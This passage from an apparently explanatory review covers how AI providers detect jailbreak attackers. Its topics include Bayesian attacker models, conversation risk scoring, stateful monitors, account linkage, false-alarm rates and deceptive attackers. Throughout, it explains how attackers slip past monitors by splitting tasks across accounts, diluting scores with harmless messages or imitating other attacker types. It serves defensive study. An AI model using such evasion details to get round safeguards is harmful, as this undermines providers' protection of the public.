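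The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to train four defenders. The first faced only the ransomware attacker, and the second faced only the spy. The third faced one or the other at random and learned a single strategy. The fourth also faced both, but learned two strategies and a "manager" that regularly chose between them.

The two defenders trained against both types did best overall. The one with a manager won 17.6% of games on average and the one with a single strategy won 17.25%, so separate strategies for the two types added almost nothing. No defender won more than 31% of games against ransomware or 4.6% against the spy. Galinkin and colleagues attribute these low win rates partly to their assumptions about how often the defender notices an attack.

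They also conclude that a defence learned against one type transfers to the other, although it works less well than a defence trained for that type. The evidence for this is mixed. They say the defender trained only against the spy kept some of its skill against ransomware, but it did very badly against ransomware when they averaged the middle half of its scores to reduce the effect of unusual games. This was also a fairly easy test of transfer, because the unseen type was the only other type in the simulation and used the same actions.

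Later work gives the idea some support. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) used a public competition that provides two scripted attackers, B-Line and Meander. A defender trained against both scored slightly higher against Meander than one trained against Meander alone, apparently because experience with a second attacker led to a better general strategy. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) also tested each defender against the one of these two attackers it hadn't trained on, and says it used no others because designing new attackers is difficult. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the same two simple programs.

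Attackers that search for weaknesses are much harder to stop. *Trident* (2026) used language models to write new attack strategies that reduced the performance of four leading defenders by an average of 628%. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) warns that a defender may become less effective when attackers gain abilities it wasn't trained against.

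These results favour training a shared defence on as many types of attacker as possible. They don't show that it would beat an individual model of a well-known attacker, because none of the comparisons included such a model.

### The cost of judging someone by a short record

An individual model can also harm people who aren't dangerous. In the invented population, between five and six attackers are likely to succeed at least once in their first two attempts. About two of them are casual, two persistent and two expert. An estimate based only on each person's own record gives all of them a success rate of at least 50%. If the provider suspended them all, about two thirds would not be experts, and it would miss the other eight experts.

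The invented population contains only attackers, but a real service has many more harmless users than attackers. Suppose 10,000 students and other curious people each send two requests that look like jailbreak attempts, and the provider's software wrongly records 1% of these requests as successful. About 199 of these people would have at least one recorded success. They would outnumber the attackers with early successes by more than 30 to one, and fewer than 1% of all the people with a recorded success would be experts.

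The provider can use these probabilities to decide whether a suspension is worthwhile. Suppose that suspending an expert after two attempts prevents 9.8 successes, and that wrongly suspending anyone else does as much harm as two successes. Suspension is then worthwhile if the probability of an expert is above 2/(2 + 9.8), or about 17%. Among attackers alone, someone with an early success has about a 35% chance of being an expert, so the provider would suspend them. Including harmless users in the calculation lowers that chance to below 1%, so the provider should not suspend them. A prior based only on confirmed attackers would therefore lead the provider to suspend many innocent people.

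More data corrects most of these mistakes, but it makes things worse for a security researcher. A professional tester might make 100 attempts and succeed ten times, like an expert attacker. Bayes' rule would make it almost 100% likely that this person is an expert. That is correct about the person's skill, but it doesn't show what they plan to do with the results. For that, the provider needs other evidence, such as the subject of the requests or a register of approved researchers.

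How the provider responds also affects whether it can discover its mistakes. A suspended account produces no further attempts, so a wrong estimate goes uncorrected unless the person appeals. A temporary, stricter filter does less harm to a curious user and lets the provider keep recording the user's activity, but the provider must account for the filter when interpreting later failed attempts.

Even an accurate individual model intrudes on privacy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that models of personal style could reveal the identities of people trying to stay anonymous, and that such methods have often been used against marginalised groups. A provider that builds detailed models of suspected attackers would hold the same kind of information about every researcher and curious user it had wrongly suspected.

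## Linking attempts to one attacker across conversations and accounts

All the methods for inferring an attacker's type depend on linkage, which is establishing that several requests, conversations or accounts belong to the same attacker. Suppose an expert from the invented population of 1,000 attackers opens a new account, fails twice and abandons it. These two failures lower the probability that the account belongs to an expert from 1% to 0.8%, because experts fail less often than anyone else. If the expert spreads all 100 attempts over 50 accounts, two per account, about 40 of the accounts will contain only failures, and each will have the same 0.8% probability of belonging to an expert. A defender who could link the 50 accounts would see about ten successes in 100 attempts and would be almost certain that they came from an expert.

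The 1% prior is also wrong when attackers use many accounts, because it is the experts' share of attackers and the defender needs their share of accounts. If the ten experts used 50 accounts each and everyone else used one, experts would own 500 of the 1,490 accounts. The prior that a new account belongs to an expert would then be 34%, and two failures would lower it only to 29%. But the defender can't know that experts use about 50 accounts each without already having linked some experts' accounts.

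### Combining risk scores in a conversation

Linkage is easiest within a conversation, because the service already knows which messages belong to it. A classifier can give each message a risk score from 0 to 1, but the service then has to combine these into one score for the conversation. An obvious method is a weighted average,

(w_1 s_1 + … + w_n s_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n),

where s_i is the score of message i and w_i is its weight, which might be larger for recent messages. This average can never exceed the highest single score, M. Replacing every score with M can't make the average smaller, and the formula then gives exactly M.

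Suppose the service blocks a conversation when the weighted average of its message scores reaches 0.7. An attacker whose messages all score 0.5 is never blocked, because the average stays at 0.5 whether they send four messages or 1,000. Harmless messages lower the average. If the weights rise steadily from 1 for the first message to 2 for the last, a message that scores 0.9 followed by nine that score 0 gives an average of only 0.06.

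Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proposes a different formula for filters that have to decide too quickly to consult a language model. The filter searches each message for several categories of suspicious phrase, such as instructions to take on an unrestricted role or claims that an administrator has given permission. Each category has a weight, and a message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. The score for the conversation is

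peak + 0.45m + 0.15(c − 1) + bonuses,

where the peak is the highest message score, m is the share of messages that match any category, and c is the number of different categories matched. The bonuses are 0.2 if the scores keep rising over at least three messages and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same text. The filter caps the total at 1 and blocks the conversation at 0.7.

The next table applies both methods to three of Corll's examples.

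| Message scores | Categories matched | Weighted average | Peak plus accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The new formula blocks the second and third conversations, while the weighted average blocks none. But the formula accumulates less than its name suggests, because m is an average. Without bonuses, two suspicious messages out of two give the same score as 20 out of 20. If each suspicious message scores 0.5 and all match the same category, two out of four give 0.73 and lead to a block, while 20 out of 100 give only 0.59.

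A cumulative sum, one of the methods that inspired the formula, does grow with the number of attempts. For example, the filter could subtract 0.2 from each message's score, keep a running total that never falls below zero, and raise an alarm when the total reaches 2. Seven messages in a row that each score 0.5 would then trigger the alarm. But the total returns to zero if enough harmless messages come between the suspicious ones.

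Corll tested the formula on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones. It detected 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless conversations. These results are encouraging for such a simple method, but they probably overstate how well it would work in practice. The attack conversations were synthetic. Almost all the harmless ones were real, but Corll used only those in which every message was labelled non-toxic, which left out rude but harmless users. The formula detected no attacks in two other datasets, in which the attackers used innocent wording. Corll left these datasets out of the main results as a different kind of problem.

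The results also depend heavily on the settings. Raising the multiplier of m from 0.375 to 0.4 increased detection from 77.4% to 89.8%, because conversations in which every message scored 0.3 then just reached the threshold of 0.7. Real attacks are unlikely to have such uniform scores. Corll says that the final test used different conversations from those used to choose the settings. But the chart of results for different settings lists exactly the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as the final test, which casts doubt on this.

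Any method that adds up evidence can count the same evidence several times. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a certain phrase is three times as likely to appear in an attacker's message as in anyone else's. If five messages contain the phrase and each is independent evidence, Bayes' rule raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 20%. But a novelist who asks a model to play a villain may use the phrase in every message for the same innocent reason. The five messages then provide little more evidence than one, and the probability should be closer to 0.3%. Role play and creative writing were among the main causes of Corll's false alarms.

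### Keeping evidence about an account

A detector that evaluates each conversation separately keeps no information from one to the next. A stateful monitor evaluates a request together with earlier ones. It can't reprocess a user's whole history every time, so its designers have to decide what information it should keep.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues studied this problem in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), focusing on users who split a harmful task into requests that look harmless separately. They wrote 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models refused to answer, and derived the harmful requests from these. The harmless requests came from an existing set of questions about hazardous subjects, which the models almost always answered. The detectors therefore had to tell apart two kinds of technical question, which is harder than telling biology from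 ordinary conversation.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a small model for classifying unsafe text, scored 0.71 on single jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on single requests from a split task. Training it on a fifth of the data raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

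They then tried to classify whole users, each with between 10 and 400 requests. A simple monitor reads only the most recent requests, so it misses harmful ones that were followed by many harmless ones. Their alternative keeps the 30 requests with the highest risk scores, however old they are, and has a language model judge them together. Suppose 20 of a user's 400 requests are harmful and spread evenly over time. The last 100 requests will contain about five of them, but the list of 30 could contain all 20 if the risk scores are accurate.

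Keeping this list raised the AUC of the retrained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79. It raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because that model could reason about how the requests fitted together. Mixing in many harmless requests still caused far more false alarms with every detector. The experiment also simulated users by drawing requests at random, whereas a real student's questions tend to follow a course or project, which a detector could mistake for an attacker's plan.

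Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that a monitor should keep a list of what each user has obtained instead of a selection of suspicious messages. Experts first divide each harmful project into the capabilities it requires. A phishing attack, for example, might need a form that collects passwords, a template for an email and instructions for hosting a website. After each session, a language model reads only the AI assistant's outputs and marks which capabilities they provided. If v_j is the list of yes-or-no marks for session j, the user's inventory after n sessions is

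V = v_1 OR v_2 OR … OR v_n.

Once a capability is in the inventory, it stays there, and obtaining it again changes nothing. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the capabilities needed for any one project. Suppose a project needs five capabilities and the threshold is three. A user who obtains one in March, another in May and a third in June reaches the threshold in June, even with 200 harmless sessions in between.

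Isak and Dressman compared three detectors that used the same language model on 336 scenarios. One judged every session separately. Another, the compression detector, kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of harmful capabilities and judged them together. In the next table, recall is the share of attacks detected, precision is the share of flagged cases that were attacks, and F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

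| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compression | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% (calculated from the other two figures) | 84.0% |

Combining evidence from several sessions clearly helped. The evidence that Magnet's list is better than the compression detector's 20 messages is much weaker. If about half the scenarios were attacks, the difference in recall is about five attacks, which could easily be due to chance.

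A further test repeated the messages from one session up to 25 times, to see whether copies would displace other evidence from the compression detector's limited memory. Its recall fell from 59% without copies to 43% with 25, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But recall varied erratically in between, and with 15 copies it was 71% for the compression detector and 62% for Magnet. Copies can't remove anything from Magnet's inventory, so the changes in its recall presumably reflect random variation in the test. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors, although the paper's introduction says that doing so weakened the compression detector.

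Magnet can detect only projects that experts have already divided into capabilities, and the attacks in the study covered only two projects, phishing and making an incendiary weapon. It also assumes that each attacker uses one account. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that attackers could spread their activity over several accounts, and suggest that future versions link users by payment method, device, login token or IP address.

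Because the inventory never shrinks, long-standing users may also cause false alarms. A web developer, for example, might collect several parts of a phishing kit through ordinary work. Suppose each harmless session has a 1% chance of providing each of the five capabilities, independently of the others. Fewer than 1% of harmless users will have at least three capabilities after ten sessions, but 74% will after 100. A provider could reduce this problem by comparing users only with others who have been active for as long, or by removing old entries, though removal would also help a patient attacker.

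### Comparing requests from different accounts

A monitor can also look for attacks without first deciding who owns each account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups similar requests from all users as they arrive. A standard monitor first gives each request a risk score. The system then converts the request's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and adds the request to the group with the closest average. If no group is close enough, it starts a new one. When a group has collected enough suspicious requests from different sessions, or a new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to allow the new request.

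Comparing a new request with group averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. The researchers report that about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay. They tested the system on simulated traffic containing 50 cyberattacks, each split across several accounts, and counted an attack as detected if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new system detected 65.8% of attacks and refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor, using the same language model, detected 55% at the same false alarm rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new system detected between 81.1% and 87.2% of attacks with false alarm rates of 2.35% to 3.09%, while the standard monitor detected 75.0% with a false alarm rate of 2.72%.

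These rates measure different things. An attack spread over many conversations gives the monitor many chances to refuse something, whereas the false alarm rate is for a single harmless conversation. At a rate of 1.47%, a harmless user with 20 conversations would have about a 26% chance of at least one refusal if false alarms were independent. The comparison between the two monitors is still fair because the researchers measured both in the same way.

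Six people also spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the system. They had full access to its scores and groups, and produced more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. The exercise showed that changes in vocabulary could split one attack between several groups, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the system to address both problems.

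A monitor designed for attacks split between accounts also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. People who were refused tended to send variations of the same prompt, even after switching user IDs. As related activity built up in other sessions, the monitor flagged more of their requests. Within one conversation, more text helped the monitor only at first. These results come from six people working on a limited set of tasks and may not hold for a larger population of attackers.

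Similar wording doesn't establish that requests came from the same person, because casual attackers copy prompts that experts publish. Grouping the copies is acceptable if the provider only wants to refuse the prompt. Treating the group as one attacker with many accounts would be a mistake, since the provider might then ban casual attackers for what somebody else did.

### Deciding whether two accounts belong to the same person

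To link accounts to a person, a provider needs evidence about identity, such as payment details, devices or writing style. It can combine these signals using Bayes' rule. Suppose a provider bans an attacker, 10,000 people open accounts the next day, and there is a 50% chance that the attacker is among them. The prior probability that any one of these accounts belongs to the attacker is 1 in 20,000.

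A new account whose writing style matches the banned one is only weak evidence of a returning attacker. If 80% of returning attackers and 1% of other people match, a match raises the probability that the same person runs both accounts to only 0.4%, because about 100 of the new accounts will match by chance. Matching payment details are much stronger evidence. If half of returning attackers reuse a payment card and only 1 in 100,000 other new users shares it, a match raises the probability to 71%. If both match and the two signals are independent, the probability is 99.5%. The signals are less reliable for a family, whose members may share a card, a device and an address.

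Writing style can also show that one account has had more than one user. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a method that looks for sudden changes in a social media account's style, which may mean that the owner has sold the account or automated it. A provider that found such a change could start a new record from that date, so that a new owner would not inherit the old one's history. The survey also covers methods that find networks of fake accounts by combining the accounts' text with the connections between them.

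The defender can weight a possible link between accounts by its probability. Suppose two accounts each have one success in two attempts. Considered separately, each has about a 34% chance of belonging to an expert from the invented population. If they belong to the same attacker, two successes in four attempts give about a 90% chance. If all the evidence together suggests a 60% probability that the accounts are linked, the defender can average the two results, with weights of 60% for linked and 40% for separate, and get about 67%. This uses evidence that keeping the accounts separate would discard, and avoids the overconfidence of merging them completely.

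Sometimes providers have no identity signal. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, proved that a provider can't tell from request records alone which unlinked accounts are pooling their answers. They suggest adding other evidence, such as more reliable identity links, reputation, payment information or privacy-preserving credentials, and using rate limits to make repeated attempts harder. Providers could also restrict what people can do with the answers, for example with narrower permissions, restricted tools or sandboxes (isolated environments for running software).

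### Bans and returning attackers

AI providers already investigate and ban accounts. In 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets around the world. According to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the attackers divided the operation into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive work, and Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues add that Anthropic responded partly by banning the accounts involved, but note that its report doesn't specify how the attackers divided their activity between identities, so the case doesn't show whether a monitor limited to one account would have been enough.

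An OpenAI report from February 2025 described a different kind of campaign, in which people used language models at each stage of fraudulent job applications. Writing a cover letter or preparing for an interview question is normal on its own, so Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that the provider had to consider many sequences of requests together. Isak and Dressman also cite reports of attackers using several accounts, sessions or models to improve harmful outputs. Magnet's assumption that each attacker uses one account would be false if such attackers divided their work between accounts.

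A ban is useful even if the attacker can return, because opening another account takes time and may require a new phone number or payment card. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that stronger identity or payment checks would make returning harder, and that frequent switching between accounts may be detectable. How much a ban achieves depends on how many attackers come back and how long it takes them. A provider that doesn't link returning attackers to their old accounts can't measure either, and may count ten visits by one person as ten new attackers.

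Bans also shorten the records the defender learns from. Suppose a provider bans every account after ten attempts. An expert from the invented population who made 100 attempts, opening a new account after each ban, would appear as ten attackers with ten attempts each. About a third of these accounts would have no successes, even though the expert succeeded about ten times overall.

### False alarms among a million accounts

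Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to repeat attackers. Its detector flags 99% of the attackers' accounts and 0.1% of the rest.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat attackers | 100 | 99 |
| Everyone else | 999,900 | about 1,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 1,099 |

Only about 9% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. To raise that share to 90% without missing more attackers, the provider would need to reduce the false alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90,000. Improving detection from 99% to 100% would add only one attacker and leave the share at about 9%.

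The detectors in recent studies have much higher false alarm rates than the one in this example. The system that groups similar requests has a detection rate of 65.8% and a false alarm rate of 1.47%. If those rates applied to accounts, it would flag about 66 attackers and 14,700 other people, so fewer than one in 200 flagged accounts would belong to an attacker. Magnet's precision of about 95% also depends on the scenarios in its test, a large share of which were attacks. In this example, only 1 in 10,000 accounts belongs to an attacker.

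Repeated checks produce more false alarms. A provider that ran the detector every month would flag about 12,000 innocent account holders at least once in a year if the errors were independent. In practice, the detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly because they write crime fiction or work in computer security. That would reduce the number of people affected but make the service much worse for those groups.

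A flag with a 9% chance of being right can still justify a closer look. Suppose trained reviewers correctly confirm 90% of the flagged attackers and wrongly confirm 5% of the other flagged people. They would confirm about 89 attackers and 50 innocent people, so 64% of those confirmed would be attackers. In the earlier example of suspending an expert, suspension was worthwhile when the chance that the person was an attacker was above about 17%. If the same threshold applies here, the provider could suspend people whom reviewers confirm, but should not suspend anyone on the automatic flag alone. The improvement depends on the reviewers having information that the detector lacked. If they read the same messages and are misled by the same phrases, they will confirm many more of its mistakes.

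### Shared accounts, privacy and appeals

An account can combine the records of several people. Suppose 30 students share one school account, and each makes two failed jailbreak attempts out of curiosity, for a total of 60. Bayes' rule would attribute these failures to an expert under the invented population's original definitions, and almost certainly to a single persistent attacker under the more flexible stopping rules. Both answers are wrong because the list of types assumes one person per account. A provider could add a type for shared accounts, using evidence such as simultaneous sessions or many devices. It could also refuse particular requests instead of banning the account, since a ban would affect everyone at the school.

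Linking attempts more reliably requires more personal information. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that strong identity checks make a service less private and harder to access. Requiring official documents might exclude people who don't have them, and someone seeking advice about abuse or illness may have good reason not to give a name. Comparing conversations across accounts also means processing the messages of many harmless users to find a few attackers.

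Magnet needs less information than some other methods because it can store a short list of capabilities instead of whole conversations. Even so, an entry suggesting that someone has obtained part of a weapon is sensitive. Deleting old records protects privacy and can also improve accuracy. In the two-month exercise described above, some false alarms came from suspicious but ambiguous requests that stayed in memory too long. However, a monitor that deletes records after 30 days can't link attempts made two months apart.

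People who lose access need a way to challenge the decision, and some kinds of evidence are easier to challenge than others. A provider using Magnet could tell a user which capabilities led to the flag, though it might withhold some details to avoid helping real attackers. A web developer could then explain why their work required those capabilities. When the evidence comes from a group of similar requests, much of it is other people's conversations, which the provider usually can't show to the user. The provider could instead have an independent reviewer examine the full evidence.

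Successful appeals are a poor measure of how often the detector is wrong. Suppose the provider bans all 1,099 flagged accounts in the example, 91% of which were flagged wrongly, and 50 people appeal successfully. The appeals alone might suggest an error rate of about 5%. Many innocent people will move to another service instead of appealing, and others may not know that they can appeal. To measure the error rate, the provider should thoroughly investigate a random sample of flagged accounts.

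## Keeping the model accurate when attackers adapt or deceive

A model of attackers becomes less accurate when the attackers change, even if the defender has linked every attempt to the right person. Suppose a provider facing the invented population of 1,000 attackers finds that the success rate over all attempts has risen from 2.6% to 3.9%. The table gives four possible causes, each with an example that would produce this rise. The last two columns show what the provider would see among attackers active both before and after the rise, and among new arrivals.

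| Cause | Example | Attackers active in both periods | New attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn | Persistent attackers' success rate rises from 1% to 4.4% | Succeed more often than they did before | Succeed as often as earlier newcomers |
| The mix of types changes | Ten more experts arrive | No change | Succeed more often than earlier newcomers |
| A new method spreads | A published prompt raises casual attackers' success rate from 0.1% to 3.5% | Succeed more often once the prompt is public | Succeed more often once the prompt is public |
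| Someone manipulates the data | One attacker resends a working prompt 64 times to draw reviewers to a harmless subject | A few accounts change | A few accounts may look unusual |

The provider should first replay a stored set of old attempts. If those attempts now succeed more often, the defence has changed, and the attackers may be behaving as before.

To check whether attackers are learning, the provider can follow a fixed group, such as everyone who first attacked in January, and compare its results in January and June. It should leave out anyone who stopped in between, since the average success rate also rises when casual attackers leave. One person's record is usually too short for this check, because a persistent attacker's expected successes in 20 attempts rise only from 0.2 to 0.9. Across all 90 persistent attackers, the expected total rises from 18 to 79.

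Comparing the first few attempts of each month's newcomers shows whether the mix of attackers has changed. This check depends on linking accounts that belong to the same attacker, because otherwise an expert who returns on a new account after a ban looks like a newcomer.

The provider can check for a new method by grouping successful requests by wording and recalculating the success rate without each group. If leaving out one group brings the rate back to about 2.6%, that group's method explains the rise. To check for manipulation, the provider can refit the model without each attacker in turn and see how much the recommended defence changes. A large change shows whose records are worth examining, but it doesn't prove dishonesty, since ten honest experts account for 83% of the successes in this population.

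### One attacker who misleads a pooled model

A defender can't leave out one attacker at a time if the records don't identify the attackers, as with most poaching data. Nguyen and colleagues studied how much harm a single deceptive attacker can do in that situation. In their model, the defender fits one λ to all recorded attacks and then chooses the best defence for that λ. Most attackers behave normally, but one fully rational attacker controls a fixed share of the attacks and chooses them to make the later defence as weak as possible.

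Suppose, for example, that a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. An unguarded A is worth 3 to an attacker and an unguarded B is worth 1, while a guarded target is worth nothing. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. While the defender collects data, the guard spends half the time at each target, so an attack on A gains 1.5 on average and an attack on B gains 0.5. The ordinary attackers have a λ of 2 and choose A 88% of the time. The rational attacker makes 30% of all attacks.

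| | Rational attacker is honest | Rational attacker deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Its attacks during data collection | All on A | All on B |
| Fitted λ | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Guard's time at A afterwards | 80% | 100% |
| Rational attacker's later gain per attack | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary attackers' later gain per attack | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Defender's later loss per attack | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The fitted λ is the value at which the model's predicted average gain matches the average gain in the records. The deceiver lowers the recorded average by attacking the less valuable target, B, so the fitted λ falls. The defender concludes that attackers mostly ignore guards and keeps its guard at the more valuable target all the time. The deceiver can then attack B without risk. Ordinary attackers also do better, because the defender uses one λ and one plan for everyone.

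Deception during data collection reduces the attacker's immediate gains. In this example, the attacker gives up one unit on each deceptive attack and gains about 0.2 more on each later attack, so it takes just over five later attacks to make up for each deceptive one. Nguyen and colleagues count only the later gains, not the initial loss.

The simulations used five random defence strategies for each game, with 50 non-deceptive attacks against each strategy, and then added attacks from a rational attacker who was either honest or deceptive. Each plotted point is an average over more than 3,000 games. In games with 40 targets, deception reduced the fitted λ to a very low value, raised the deceiver's average gain significantly and lowered the defender's. The effect grew quickly as the deceiver's share of attacks increased, and deception worked best when the other attackers chose almost at random.

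These results come from games with computer-generated payoffs. In these games, the deceiver knows how the defender learns and what the other attackers have done, but a real poacher or jailbreaker would have to guess both.

### Planning for a deceptive attacker

Butler, Nguyen and Sinha offer a defence for this situation in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*. A deceiver with a limited share of the attacks can shift the fitted λ only by a limited amount, so the defender can work backwards from the fitted value to a range of possible values for the ordinary attackers.

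In the two-target example, suppose the defender has a fitted λ of 0.5 and knows that a deceiver made 30% of the attacks. If all the deceiver's attacks were on B, the ordinary attackers have a λ of 2. If they were all on A, the ordinary attackers have a λ of about 0, meaning they chose roughly at random. The true value must be between these two.

Butler and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that the deceiver does whatever will benefit it most later. They prove that the λ values consistent with a given fitted λ then form a single interval, and they find its ends by binary search. The search tries the middle of the remaining range, calculates the fitted λ that the best deception would produce, and discards the half that can't contain the end. The defender then picks the plan that does best against the rational attacker and the worst λ in the interval. In the example, planning for a λ of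 2 puts the guard at A about 79% of the time and reduces the average loss from 0.92 to 0.74.

Tests of the method used the same numbers of strategies and attacks as the earlier study and averaged the results over at least 200 games. A defender using the method did significantly better than one that ignored deception, and the deceiver did worse. The deceiver's gain even fell as its share of attacks grew, because the defender knew that share and planned mainly for a fully rational opponent.

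The method assumes that the defender knows this share, but rangers are unlikely to know what fraction of the snares a deceiver set. It also assumes that the deceiver expects a naive defender. A deceiver who anticipated the method might choose a different deception.

### Pretending to be another type

A defender who can link attacks to individuals may avoid this problem by estimating each attacker's type separately, but an attacker can also imitate another type. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, studied this in games of two or three rounds, where the defender updates its beliefs about the attacker's type after each attack. An attacker may choose a less rewarding target in one round to mislead the defender in later rounds.

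With two types of attacker, attackers lied most when the defender was unsure which type it faced. If the defender's prior probability for a type was close to 0% or 100%, a single misleading attack could do little to change it. Attackers also lied more when there were more targets and less when the defender had enough guards to protect most of them. If the defender updated its beliefs as though nobody lied, the deceiver gained a lot and the defender lost a lot. The gain and the loss were both much smaller if the defender allowed for lying. It can do this by including in each type's likelihood the chance that an attacker of that type is pretending to be another.

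Imitating another type of attacker makes an attacker less effective. Suppose an expert in the invented population wants a provider to mistake them for a persistent attacker, and the provider looks only at successes and failures. Each success multiplies the odds that the attacker is an expert by ten, and about 24 failures cancel it out. The expert could keep the odds level by adding requests that are sure to fail. About 60 of every 100 attempts would have to be of this kind. The 40 real attempts would produce four expected successes, instead of the ten expected from 100 real attempts. The imitation would also be imperfect, since a persistent attacker has only about a 2% chance of succeeding four or more times in 100 attempts.

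The defender can also make imitation less attractive. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, the defender announces how it will treat each apparent type, and each attacker then chooses which type to appear to be. The defender may do best by accepting a worse result against honest attackers of one type to discourage others from imitating that type.

In the invented population, doing nothing about the 90 persistent attackers allows 18 successes. Applying the stricter filter to them halves this to nine but has drawbacks equivalent to another 18 successes, so doing nothing is better. If all ten experts imitate persistent attackers and average four successes each, doing nothing allows 58 successes. Filtering all 100 people reduces the total, including the filter's drawbacks, to the equivalent of 49, so the filter becomes the better choice, assuming the experts don't change tactics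 again.

An attacker may also keep up the pretence indefinitely. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) gives an example of an attacker that benefits from always behaving as if it had different aims. More data wouldn't expose this attacker, because its behaviour matches the false type in every round. The defender would predict that behaviour accurately but choose a defence based on the wrong idea of what the attacker wants.

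### How quickly jailbreak detectors go out of date

Most attackers probably don't try to manipulate a provider's model, but their methods change anyway. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a jailbreak detector, using 19,650 harmless requests and about 3,900 jailbreak attempts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

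The harmless requests came from real users, but the researchers simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreak attempts. They took 76 prompts from a website where people voted for jailbreaks that worked, and drew ten attempts a day from them. They assumed half the users were novices, who favoured the prompts with the most votes, and half were experienced, who favoured the prompts gaining votes fastest. This mix never changed, so any growth in missed attacks in that part of the data reflects the spread of new methods, and the dataset can't be used to estimate how much a changing mix of attackers would add to that growth.

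Retraining the detector every week almost eliminated missed jailbreaks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period. The retrained detector caught 99.7%, whether it learned from labels made by people or from its own labels, which were free.

The detector's own labels were less reliable when it began with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month. The next table shows the share of jailbreaks it caught in that case while wrongly flagging 0.3% of harmless requests. Without any retraining, it caught 95.5%.

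| Retraining | Labels from people | The detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Monthly | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |

A detector that labels its own data can follow gradual change but not sudden change. Piet and colleagues tested the weekly detector on two kinds of automated attack that were not in its training data. Among attacks that had produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. If such attacks became common, the detector would label most of them harmless and train on those wrong labels the following week.

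To find unfamiliar attacks, the researchers built a second system that detects attacks by what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful question with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the same two kinds of attack, respectively, but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to get around it, so it would probably do worse against attackers who did try.

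### Learning new methods in 2026

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor retrains a filter it sells to businesses. When staff confirm that a new kind of harmful request is getting past the filter, language models write about 4,000 related examples, some harmful and some harmless. The system keeps the examples that the current filter classifies wrongly or with low confidence, along with some easier ones, and trains a new version on them. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's earlier process.

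From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor examples. The filter's F1 score on one new subject, false claims about territory, rose from 22% to 99%. Each round retrains the filter on examples from all earlier rounds, and its scores on earlier threats stayed high. These results are good, but several of the researchers work for Sangfor and chose the six threats they report in detail.

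Staff can't respond to a new attack method until they know it has appeared. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents an alarm designed to react to new methods but not to switches between known ones. It compares the last ten attack prompts with each known method and measures how poorly the best match fits. The alarm goes off if the fit is poor three times in a row.

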